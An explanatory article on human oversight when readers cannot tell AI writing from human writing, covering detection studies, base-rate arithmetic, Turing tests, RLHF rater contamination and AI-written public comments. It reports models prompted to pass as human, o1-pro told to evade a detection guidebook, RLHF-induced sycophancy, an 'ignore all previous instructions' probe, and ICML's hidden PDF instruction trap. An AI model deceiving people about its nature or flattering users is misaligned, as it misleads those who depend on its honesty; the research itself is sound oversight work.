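# Human Oversight When People Cannot Tell AI Writing from Human Writing

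## What does human oversight of AI depend on?

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. They measure its success by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. In one of their examples, a hospital uses software to look for bleeding in head scans. A senior radiologist audits the resulting diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the software's performance.

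Human oversight requires more than having a person somewhere in the process. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) reserves the term "human overseer" for someone whom an organisation has systematically prepared for the job and who is in a position to monitor the system and intervene. European law sets a similar standard for high-risk AI systems, such as those that identify people from biometric data. Under the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. These duties do not apply yet. In June 2026 the Council of the EU postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*,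 a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

An overseer of this kind watches one particular system and already knows where the output came from, so nothing on that list concerns recognising AI writing. Many other checks start with a text of unknown origin. Teachers, editors and research firms have traditionally assumed that a person wrote the essays, manuscripts and survey answers they receive. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have undermined that assumption, and readers mostly cannot tell who wrote a text by reading it more closely. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 recent studies and found that people on average do not reliably do better than guessing.

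### Three decisions an overseer may face

How much it matters that people cannot tell AI writing from human writing depends on what the overseer has to decide. The overseer may have to decide who wrote a text, whether the text is right, or whether its evaluator is a person.

Deciding whether a person or an AI system produced a text is an authorship judgment. A university marker grading an essay that a student was supposed to write alone needs this judgment to enforce the rule and to treat the essay as evidence of what the student knows, but can notice that the physics is wrong without it. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), a study at Durham University, human markers gave almost the same average mark to student essays (66.2) and AI essays (66.4), although the marks for the AI essays did not measure any student's understanding.

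A marker may need more than a correct guess about who wrote an essay. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) distinguishes three tasks that require different evidence: sorting a text by whether it resembles human or machine prose, tracing it to the process that produced it, and vouching for how it was written, for example that a particular student wrote it alone in the exam room. A marker who wants to discipline a student is making a claim about that student's conduct, and the essay's resemblance to typical AI prose is weak support for that claim.

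People can judge whether a text is correct, sound or good even when they cannot tell whether a person or an AI wrote it. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, showed 697 people tweets on topics such as vaccines and climate change. Twitter users had written half of the tweets, and GPT-3, an early large language model, had written the rest. Participants averaged 0.50 when judging who had written a tweet, which is the score expected from guessing. When judging whether a tweet was true, they scored 0.78 for accurate tweets and 0.91 for false ones. The topics probably helped, since many of the false claims were well known (a flat Earth, homeopathy for cancer), and a reader with no background knowledge would have had less basis for judging. Authorship affected the truth scores, mostly for accurate tweets. Participants recognised 84%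 of GPT-3's accurate tweets but only 72% of those by people. The gap was small for false tweets, where they spotted 92% of those by people and 89% of those by GPT-3.

Researchers have sometimes asked people only whether an item is "real" or "fake", which blurs whether a machine wrote it with whether it is true. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, point out that a machine's paraphrase of a true story is not misinformation, and they had participants rate source and authenticity on separate scales.

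Knowing who or what wrote a text does not tell readers whether it is correct, either. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, told 162 people that an AI system had extracted a set of answers from science articles, and asked them to mark each answer right or wrong. About 30% were wrong, so a participant who accepted everything would have scored about 70%. Participants who could consult the full article scored 85.7%. Others saw only an AI-written explanation of each answer and scored 80.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. But they accepted 86.5% of the answers, compared with 71.5% in the group with the article. These averages imply that the people with the article caught roughly 74% of the wrong answers, and those with the AI explanation roughly 41%. Both groups knew that an AI had produced the answers, so the difference came from what they had to check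 them against.

The remaining decision is who evaluates the AI. A company may pay people online to rate its chatbot's answers, and some of those people will have another chatbot do the work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from paid online workers. The most common purpose was evaluating the output of AI models (58%), and 44 of the 100 had seen responses that they attributed to a language model. Most of them relied on impressions of style or on suspiciously fast completion, so the count of 44 is uncertain, and it may well be too low.

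Some researchers screen for AI-written responses. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers compared pairs of literary excerpts and explained their choices in writing. The researchers ran the explanations through a detector, a program that infers AI authorship from the text alone, and excluded every participant who had used AI to write them. A bare rating or a click on "answer B" contains too little text for a detector to classify, according to *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025).

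The company in this example could still check the accuracy of the ratings by mixing in answers whose correctness it already knows and seeing how each worker scores them. It would not need to know whether a person did the scoring. This check would be enough if the company wanted only accuracy, but not if it wanted to know what people prefer or if a rule required a human decision. Article 14, for example, requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing and border control.

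### How human ratings become a training signal

Ratings also shape AI systems, most directly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, typically by asking people to choose between two answers to the same prompt, and use these to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they score new answers from the language model with the reward model and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps this adjustment from moving the language model too far from its starting point. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out the standard version, in which the predicted probability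 that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%.

Human raters make a limited number of judgments, but these judgments, including the mistaken ones, influence every answer the finished model gives. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that raters may respond to length, persuasiveness or agreement with their own views, in which case training rewards those qualities whether or not the answer is correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, among the results.

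RLHF depends on people judging the content of a model's answers. They don't need to judge who wrote the answers, since everyone involved knows that a model did. If a rater pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its choice, the training data records the chatbot's preference as a human one. Lambert explains that RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training. For problems with checkable answers, developers can reward the model for passing an automatic check, but human preferences remain important for qualities that can't be checked automatically.

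### How often an accusation is right

When a check does require judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text, its value depends on more than overall accuracy. Chance level, the accuracy expected from guessing, is 50% when half the texts are by AI, but the split is rarely that even outside experiments. If 10% of the texts are by AI, a judge who labels every text human is right 90% of the time but detects none of the AI texts.

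Accuracy is more informative when split into two rates. The hit rate is the share of AI-written texts that the judge marks as AI-written, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the judge marks as AI-written. One study in Ramos's review tested 63 university lecturers, who recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human texts, so their hit rate was 57% and their false positive rate was 36%. Spitale and colleagues' participants attributed 37% of GPT-3's tweets and 37% of the human tweets to AI. Because the two rates were equal, a tweet that these participants marked as AI-written was no more likely to be AI-written than one drawn at random.

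People who check the content of AI output can miss errors and can also object to correct work. *EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts could catch the mistakes of an AI system that scores teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs.

The base rate is the share of AI-written texts among all the texts being checked. Together with the other two rates it fixes how many accusations are correct:

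share correct = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

Suppose a judge is right 59% of the time on both AI and human texts, and reads 10,000 texts, of which 1,000 are by AI. The judge correctly marks 590 texts as AI, but also marks 41% of the 9,000 human texts, or 3,690, so about 14% of the marked texts are by AI. A test that marks 80% of AI texts and 1% of human texts would mark 800 AI texts and 90 human ones, so about 90% of its marked texts would be by AI. If only 100 of the 10,000 texts were by AI, the same test would mark 80 of them and 99 human texts, and that share would drop to about 45%.

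| Per 10,000 texts | Texts by AI | Correct accusations | Wrong accusations | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, 59% right on both kinds | 1,000 | 590 | 3,690 | 14% |
| Test, 80% hits, 1% false positives | 1,000 | 800 | 90 | 90% |
| Same test | 100 | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| Schnell's example, 95% hits, 5% false positives | 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Same example | 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

The accusations are unreliable mainly because of the false positive rate. Even if the judge in the first row caught every AI text, but still marked 41% of the human ones as AI, only 21% of the accusations would be correct. Anyone who wants to accuse people on this kind of evidence should first consider how often it leads to false accusations.

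Some numbers in the formula are harder to find than others. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) measured the false positive rates of two commercial detectors on essays submitted before the release of ChatGPT, when applicants could not realistically have used AI. The rates were very low when only "AI" labels were counted, and considerably higher when "mixed" labels were counted too. The rates per applicant were higher still, because each applicant submits several essays. If errors were independent, a 1% rate per essay would mean that about 4% of honest applicants who submit four essays were wrongly flagged at least once. The researchers had no record of which applicants had used AI, so they could not estimate how many AI-written essays the detectors missed, and the true base rate is also uncertain.

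A detector's score is not enough to establish whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Schnell discusses an instructor whose screen shows "98% AI-generated". Most people would read that as a 98% probability that the essay came from AI, but the figure may be a rescaled internal score or an estimate of how many sentences look machine-made. Turning it into a probability about this essay would require a base rate of AI use for the class. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) illustrates the effect of the base rate with images. If 1% of images are synthetic, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of real images, only about 48% of the flagged images are synthetic. The paper recommends using detection to prompt a closer look when no stronger record survives. A 48% chance is enough to justify that closer look, but it would be a poor reason to expel a student.

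Developers and institutions are trying several ways to oversee AI when readers can't tell who wrote a text, including watermarks hidden in a model's choice of words and debates in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Which of these checks still work, and do they establish who wrote the text, whether it is right, or whether the evaluator is a person?

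## How well can people tell AI writing from human writing?

Accuracy depends mostly on the reader. In most recent tests, people without special experience of AI writing are right between 50% and about 65% of the time, and on very short texts by capable models they do little better than guessing. A few people who regularly write and edit with language models do far better. In one experiment, five of them decided by majority vote whether a person or an AI had written each of 300 articles, and got 299 right.

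The common claim that people cannot tell AI writing from human writing is based on studies of less experienced readers. Some of the evidence is sound, but several of the studies were too small to detect an ability to tell the difference even if their readers had it.

### Studies that put readers near chance

Ramos searched Scopus, a database of scholarly publications, for work from 2025 and 2026 on text, images and voices, and reviewed 30 studies. In 17 of them, with 2,285 participants in total, the researchers were not confident that people could do better than guessing. In six, with 916 participants, the researchers reported that people could, and in the other seven they drew no clear conclusion. People had the most trouble with text. Of the 24 accuracy figures Ramos calculated for text, only two had a 95% confidence interval (a range of values that the data reasonably support) entirely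 above 50%.

Some individual results are convincing. Sixty trainee teachers sorted essays in the style of 17-year-old pupils and were right 49.9% of the time. 151 online consumers judged restaurant reviews and were right 53% of the time.

However, the count of two in 24 understates how well readers do. Most of the studies published only an overall percentage, so Ramos had to treat each rater as a single observation, however many texts that person had judged. A group's accuracy then counts as above chance only if it exceeds 50% by more than 98/√n percentage points, where n is the number of raters. Twenty raters would have to be right about 72% of the time, and eight raters about 85%. Two or three raters could not meet the threshold even with a perfect score.

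Seven of the text studies had eight raters or fewer. In one, two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but their result doesn't register as above chance. In another, six athletes and coaches were right 67% of the time about training plans, and the study is among the 17 that reported no reliable ability. Counting every judgment separately would instead overstate how certain the results are, because a hundred judgments by one person show little about how well anyone else would do. A better calculation would need each rater's score.

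A large number of participants doesn't guarantee a strong test either. Loth and colleagues had 1,054 people rate news items on a slider from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". The AI items came from six models, all now old and some small. Each model's average rating fell between 0.44 and 0.55, where 0.5 is the middle of the scale, and items written by people received nearly the same ratings. But about 98% of the items were by AI, so only around 46 of the 2,318 judgments would have concerned human writing. With so few, a rough calculation suggests that readers could have a modest ability to tell the two apart, rating a human item above an AI one 59% of the time, and still produce this result. The published counts also conflict. The paper states that each of the 1,054 people judged at least five items, which would make more than 5,000 judgments rather than 2,318.

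The short-story experiments by Deena Skolnick Weisberg's group at Villanova University were better balanced. *Bot or not*, the group's preprint, describes two experiments in which 905 adults read both a human story and a ChatGPT story and guessed the source of each. Overall, they did no better than chance. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* reports accuracy of roughly 40% in one experiment and 52% in the other. News coverage such as The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) mentioned only the 40%.

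With samples of this size, guessing would rarely produce a score as low as 40%, so the readers in that experiment probably noticed a difference between the stories but mistook the ChatGPT story for the human one. The result may depend heavily on the particular stories, since the group used only six in a related experiment on how people rate stories.

### Turing tests

Conversation lets people ask questions, which might help them tell a machine from a person. In the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and decides which is the person. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this test 1,023 times with 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants. Judges exchanged messages with the person and the machine at the same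 time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes.

Some of the models received only a brief instruction to convince the judge that they were human, along with background information such as recent news. Others were also told to adopt the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

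| System | Persona | Judges chose it as the human | Students | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | 17% | 25% |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 with a persona over the real person in 73% of games, which is a stronger result than a failure to find a difference. Yet the same model without the persona lost to the person in 64% of games, so the instructions mattered as much as the model. Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts and seven models beforehand and kept the combinations that worked best. The 73% therefore comes from a model carefully prepared to deceive, and a chatbot in everyday use would probably do worse. Judges also took ELIZA for the human in almost a quarter of its games, which suggests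 that some of their errors had little to do with the quality of the imitation.

In May 2026, Finnish researchers repeated the test with a newer model, in a language they expected to be harder for it. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 people question another participant and ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish. There was no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The model wrote its own role prompt from the instructions the human players received, and a length limit kept its answers about as long as the human ones. Of the judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were too unsure to count.

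Segersven and Henttonen predicted that judges would beat chance, and decided in advance that the model would pass if judges did not beat it by a statistically significant margin. This rule makes passing easier in a small study. The judges were right 17 times out of 33, which is compatible with a true accuracy from about 35% to 67%, so Finnish judges may be guessing, or they may be about as good as the readers in larger studies of written texts. Jones and Bergen's main result doesn't have this weakness, because both the student and Prolific judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they chose the real person.

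### Readers who beat chance

In larger and more varied tests, ordinary readers tend to score somewhat above 50%. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, collected 7,943 usable judgments from 214 people on 500 texts, half of them written by AI, across ten genres. Accuracy was around 59%, and participants leaned slightly towards answering "human". People therefore have some ability to tell the two apart, but far too little to support an accusation against any one writer. Two software detectors reached 88% on the same kind of material.

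A public quiz on hotel reviews produced a similar figure. By 20 July 2026, Lancaster University's *Text editions* had recorded 7,066 scores, averaging 9.7 correct answers out of 15, or about 65%. The players chose to take part, many after a newspaper article about AI and language and some as part of their training, so they may be better at this than the general public. *A moral Turing test* (2026), from Google DeepMind, used written justifications for moral and other choices. Participants identified the source more often than chance in every experiment, but with less than 75% accuracy.

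Specialists can do better on texts from their own field. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, gave four physicists 32 one-page research proposals, 24 of them written by AI models from mid-2025. The physicists, all co-authors of the paper, recognised 79% of the AI proposals and 72% of the human ones. Individual scores ranged from 59% to 88%. ChatGPT had lightly corrected the grammar and spelling of the human proposals, which removed some clues that the physicists might have used.

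Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, looked for the upper limit of human accuracy rather than the average. Their 19 annotators were right 87.6% of the time across 16 datasets in nine languages. Human and AI texts differed mainly in concreteness, cultural nuance and variety.

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) describes the readers with the best record of detecting AI writing. The researchers took articles of under 1,000 words from American newspapers and magazines and had AI models write a counterpart to each from its title and subtitle. They first hired five readers. Four rarely or never used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing. These four performed close to chance, marking 57% of the AI articles as AI but also about 52% of the human ones. The fifth edited AI-generated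 text every day and was almost always right. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth reader's, and all four did about as well.

These five experienced readers then judged 300 articles in five batches of 60, half by AI and half by people, and received no feedback on their mistakes. The last batch was the hardest. The researchers had paid the readers to list the clues they looked for, turned the lists into a guidebook, and instructed o1-pro, an OpenAI model, to write articles that anyone using the guidebook would mistake for human writing.

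| Reader | Hit rate, all batches | False positive rate, all batches | Hit rate, last batch | False positive rate, last batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 7% | 90% | 23% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 87% | 10% |
| 3 | 59% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| 4 | 97% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 93% | 1% | 93% | 0% |
| Majority vote | 99% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The majority vote missed one AI article and marked no human articles as AI, which was better than any individual reader did. Combining readers' judgments accounts for much of the difference. If five readers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 99% of the time. If they are each right only 59% of the time, the majority will be right about 67% of the time, so voting helps little when readers are near chance. The readers charged $2 per article, so a five-person verdict cost $10. A university might pay that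 in a disputed case, but probably not for every essay it receives.

Ramos's review doesn't include this experiment. Ramos screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 search results and acknowledges that Scopus may miss studies from fast-moving areas of computer science.

### Why the results differ so much

Practice with AI writing is the most likely explanation for the best scores. *Bot or not* supports this explanation. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI were better at identifying the stories, while those who considered themselves knowledgeable about literature were not. Using chatbots doesn't seem to be enough. Jones and Bergen asked their judges how often they used chatbots and how much they knew about language models, and neither answer consistently predicted accuracy. Of the 66 people who signed up for the Finnish test, 55 used language models at least once a month.

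Russell and colleagues' experienced readers had worked on the prose itself, as editors, copywriters or authors. But there were only five of them, and people in those jobs may read more closely than most to begin with, so the experiment can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of already being a close reader.

Short exposure does little to improve detection. In Kalashnikova and colleagues' study, people improved by only 0.1% to 0.2% as they went along. Loth and colleagues' participants got better over the first 15 to 20 items and worse after about 30, when they increasingly marked items as fake. Russell and colleagues think explicit training could make good readers better, but they didn't test it.

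Warning people that they may encounter AI may help them recognize it more than anything they could learn in an hour. In one study that Ramos reviewed, 21 women held conversations without knowing for certain whether a person or an AI was replying. Those who had been told it might be an AI identified their partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had received no warning. The study is very small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In almost every experiment on this subject, asking readers who wrote the text warns them that it might be AI. An editor reading submissions gets no such warning and may do worse than people in an experiment.

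Accuracy also depends on the kind of text. Kalashnikova and colleagues found that structured and factual formats were easier to identify than more complex genres. Very short texts have little space for patterns typical of a model to appear. In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026) tested 144 students in Tokyo on haiku, which have 17 short sound units. The students were right about 50% of the time on poems by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. But length alone doesn't help readers who don't know what to look for. In Ramos's review, twenty experienced oral surgeons read full manuscripts of around 2,500 words and were right 54% of the time.

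Stronger models are often harder to recognise, but the pattern is uneven. The students in Tokyo did somewhat better on haiku by three small models, with 59% to 67% accuracy, but were again at chance on a fourth. The physicists caught 84% of the AI proposals by ChatGPT, 81% of those by DeepSeek and 72% of those by Claude. A good reader can also do much worse when the model changes. Reader 3 in the table caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, but only 17% of those by o1-pro and none of those o1-pro wrote with the guidebook. This reader had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both often.

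### Clues that mislead

Many readers look for signs of AI writing, but often the wrong ones. The inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study took any fancy or unusual word as a sign of AI, while the experienced ones knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". The inexperienced readers also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the reverse was true, and they marked neutral prose as AI-written, which led to many false accusations. Their average confidence was 4.0 on a five-point scale, not far below the experienced readers' 4.4.

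Informal language fooled the Finnish judges as it had fooled Reader 3. They relied on wording, grammar and slang in about a third of their 178 question-by-question verdicts, and those verdicts were wrong significantly more often than right. The clue they cited most was colloquial Finnish, which the model could produce. Judges did better when they looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, and perhaps also when they probed for known weaknesses of language models. Yet those who looked for a personal life at some point in the game were less confident in their final answers.

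Jones and Bergen's judges mostly made small talk, doing so in 61% of games. They were most accurate in the few games where they wrote something bizarre to see what would happen, or tried a known trick such as telling the other party to ignore all previous instructions. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Judges were often right when they decided a partner was human because that partner didn't know something any AI would know.

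Oddi and colleagues found that students tended to credit the haiku they rated highly to human poets, but their ratings had no relation to whether they guessed correctly. Even among the physicists, who did well on average, one reviewer would treat a feature of a proposal as a sign of a human author while another treated the same feature as a sign of AI. One reviewer guessed "AI" partly because they had already guessed "human" twice.

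Habits like these explain how a group can score below 50%, as readers did in one of the short-story experiments. So telling people to read more carefully may not help if they apply the wrong test with more effort.

The experienced readers used more clues, and better ones. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. They also noticed that quotations from different people sounded alike, that conclusions were vaguely optimistic, and that the writing was predictable. One reader noticed that the models often used the same names. At least 63% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contained an Emily or a Sarah. Each reader focused on different features, which helps explain why the vote worked so well. The same clues sometimes misled them, since people also write "delve" and "crucial".

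### Experienced readers and the models of 2026

The AI articles in Russell and colleagues' study came from 2024 models, and the physicists read proposals by models from mid-2025. The Finnish test used a more recent model, but its judges weren't chosen for their experience with AI prose. None of these experiments shows how well a practised reader would do against the models in use at the end of 2026.

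AI writing still contains signs that a reader could in principle learn. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the leading models can identify AI text about as well as specialised detectors. Two of them, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, also named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some signs are large enough for a person to see. According to 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*, researchers at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind studied more than 50,000 AI-generated stories and found that these overexplained their themes and kept to neat, single-thread plots. Human stories moved around more in time and left more doubt about whether the characters had chosen well.

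Readers who look for over-explained themes might do well on current fiction, but looking for the names Emily and Sarah may no longer work. A reader's confidence doesn't show whether the signs they rely on are still useful. Editors or teachers who believe they can spot AI writing could test themselves on a few dozen texts of known origin, half by people and half by current models, in the genre they usually read. They would need to repeat the test when the models change.

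## Which kinds of oversight fail when authorship cannot be seen?

Checks that treat a text as evidence about the person behind it fail when readers can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote it. A teacher reads an essay to find out what a student can do, and a legislator counts letters to find out how many voters care. When a chatbot can produce the same essay or letters in seconds, neither can find this out from the text alone. Checks on content, such as whether a calculation is right, don't depend on who wrote it.

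| Check | What the reader infers | Why the inference breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Coursework | The student has the skill to write this | A model can supply the skill |
| Application statements and cover letters | The applicant is able, or made an effort | A tailored text no longer takes effort |
| Peer review | A qualified person read the paper | A model can review a paper that nobody has read |
| Consultations and letters to legislators | Many citizens care | One campaign can send thousands of differently worded messages |
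| Online surveys | A person gave this answer | The participant can paste the question into a chatbot |
| Paid rating of AI outputs | The label is a human judgment | The rater can copy a model's judgment |

The damage so far varies widely. On one of the better survey platforms, AI contributes to about 1% of submissions. On a large freelancing website, the link between a well-tailored cover letter and an employer's reply weakened by half within months.

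### Writing as a costly signal

Some texts are useful to a reader mainly because they take effort to write. The economist Michael Spence described the general mechanism in 1973. Suppose a tailored cover letter is worth $20 to an applicant in improved prospects, and writing one takes $10 worth of a strong applicant's time but $30 worth of a weak applicant's. Only the strong applicant will write one, so an employer can identify strong applicants by their letters. If a chatbot cuts the time to almost nothing for both, both will send tailored letters and the employer can no longer tell them apart by their letters.

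Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this idea on coding jobs at Freelancer.com, where workers send a short written proposal with a price. Before language models spread, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on a site where most prices were between $30 and $250. Tailoring reflected the time a worker had spent on the proposal, which predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Once language models had spread, employers gave much less weight to tailoring, and it no longer predicted who would finish.

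Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market with no written proposals. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Prices and profiles couldn't replace the proposals, partly because a worker's visible record, including reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

The effects in practice were milder than in the simulation. In April 2023 Freelancer.com gave some of its paying members a button that wrote a tailored letter for them, and employers could not see who had used it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications from before and after the change. The correlation between tailoring and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the button, so workers who still tailored their own letters benefited less from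 doing so. Employers relied more on reputation scores, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%, and this may make it harder for newcomers to get a first job. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion during the five months after the launch. The simulation removed the signal completely, so its figures probably overstate the early harm.

University admissions staff may similarly read a thoughtful application essay as a sign of ability or commitment. AI can even reverse this signal, since assessors in several of the studies Ramos reviewed rated the AI documents above the human ones.

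Teachers want coursework to show skill more than effort. The markers at Durham scored AI essays about as highly as students' own, so a good mark on an unsupervised essay no longer shows that the student could have written it.

### Peer review

An editor who receives a detailed review assumes that a qualified person has read the paper. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tested how far that assumption still holds. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers banned some reviewers from using language models and allowed others to use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the work.

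To enforce the ban, the organisers hid an instruction in each PDF for any language model to include two phrases in its output. They drew the phrases at random from a list of about 170,000, so a review containing both was strong evidence that the reviewer had given the file to a model. About 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban contained both phrases. The organisers caught 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers of their own, and rejected 497 of those papers.

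The trap missed most of the rule-breaking. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of responding reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model. The survey excluded people the organisers had already caught, and some other rule-breakers may not have admitted it. Among reviewers who were allowed limited use, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use.

Kim and colleagues also assigned some papers to the ban at random, and these had almost the same acceptance rate as the others (27.0% against 26.5%) and almost the same average score. This suggests that such a ban has little effect on which papers are accepted. It doesn't show that AI reviews are as good as human ones, because many reviewers in both groups used AI and neither group was supposed to let AI judge the papers. Editors also want several independent opinions, which they may not get if reviewers consult the same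 model.

### Consultations and letters to legislators

In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality agency voted 7–5 against fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Opponents had sent more than 20,000 emails to the agency, which usually receives only a handful of comments. The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI help with writing individual letters, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation. Varied letters are harder to recognise as a campaign than thousands of copies of one form letter.

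The agency's staff contacted a small sample of the senders. Five replied, and three knew nothing about the emails in their names. That is far too few replies to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were false, and CiviClick denies sending any email without consent. It is also unclear how much of the text AI wrote. Insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, but the board also faced opposition from local governments and a threat of legal action from a federal prosecutor.

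A similar dispute arose around San Francisco. At least ten emails to the Bay Area's air quality board used people's names without their consent, according to newspaper reporting cited by the Sierra Club in *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club is an environmental group that supported the Southern California rules.

Comments can mislead officials even when every sender is real and willing. Planning Magazine describes a British service that takes one objection to housing development and sends it to every project under review. A planning officer who receives the comment can't assume that the sender cares about that site, or has even heard of it.

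### Surveys and paid ratings

A survey researcher needs answers from people, so a model's answer is no substitute, even if it is correct or well written. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement of the problem in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who took paid studies on Prolific and used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched the histories with records of 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. They counted a submission as assisted if ChatGPT had answered a question or contributed materially to an answer.

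About 68% of these people had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 1% of their submissions were assisted, and that share did not rise over the three years. Twenty-one people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true share of assisted submissions could be higher, since three-quarters of the participants also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers didn't have. The share could be lower for Prolific as a whole, because the study covered only regular ChatGPT users.

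Rates of suspected AI use can be far higher on other platforms. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy and recorded their typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs. They suspected AI use in under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small paid tasks, though nobody knew for certain who had used AI. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, data quality got worse.

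A small share of AI answers may change an average only slightly. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which 10% AI assistance reduced the measured effect of a treatment from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. A study of rare opinions, or of how much people differ, would be at greater risk of distortion.

Paid ratings are easier to fake unnoticed than written answers. About 53% of the assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' study involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, which Prolific's detector for AI text does not examine. About 55% involved attitudes, preferences, evaluations or other personal responses, for which the researcher presumably wanted the participant's own view. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions and 99.7% of the rest. They paid in all 60 cases where the instructions had clearly banned AI. A credential proving that each account belonged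 to a real person would not have helped, since real people held all the accounts.

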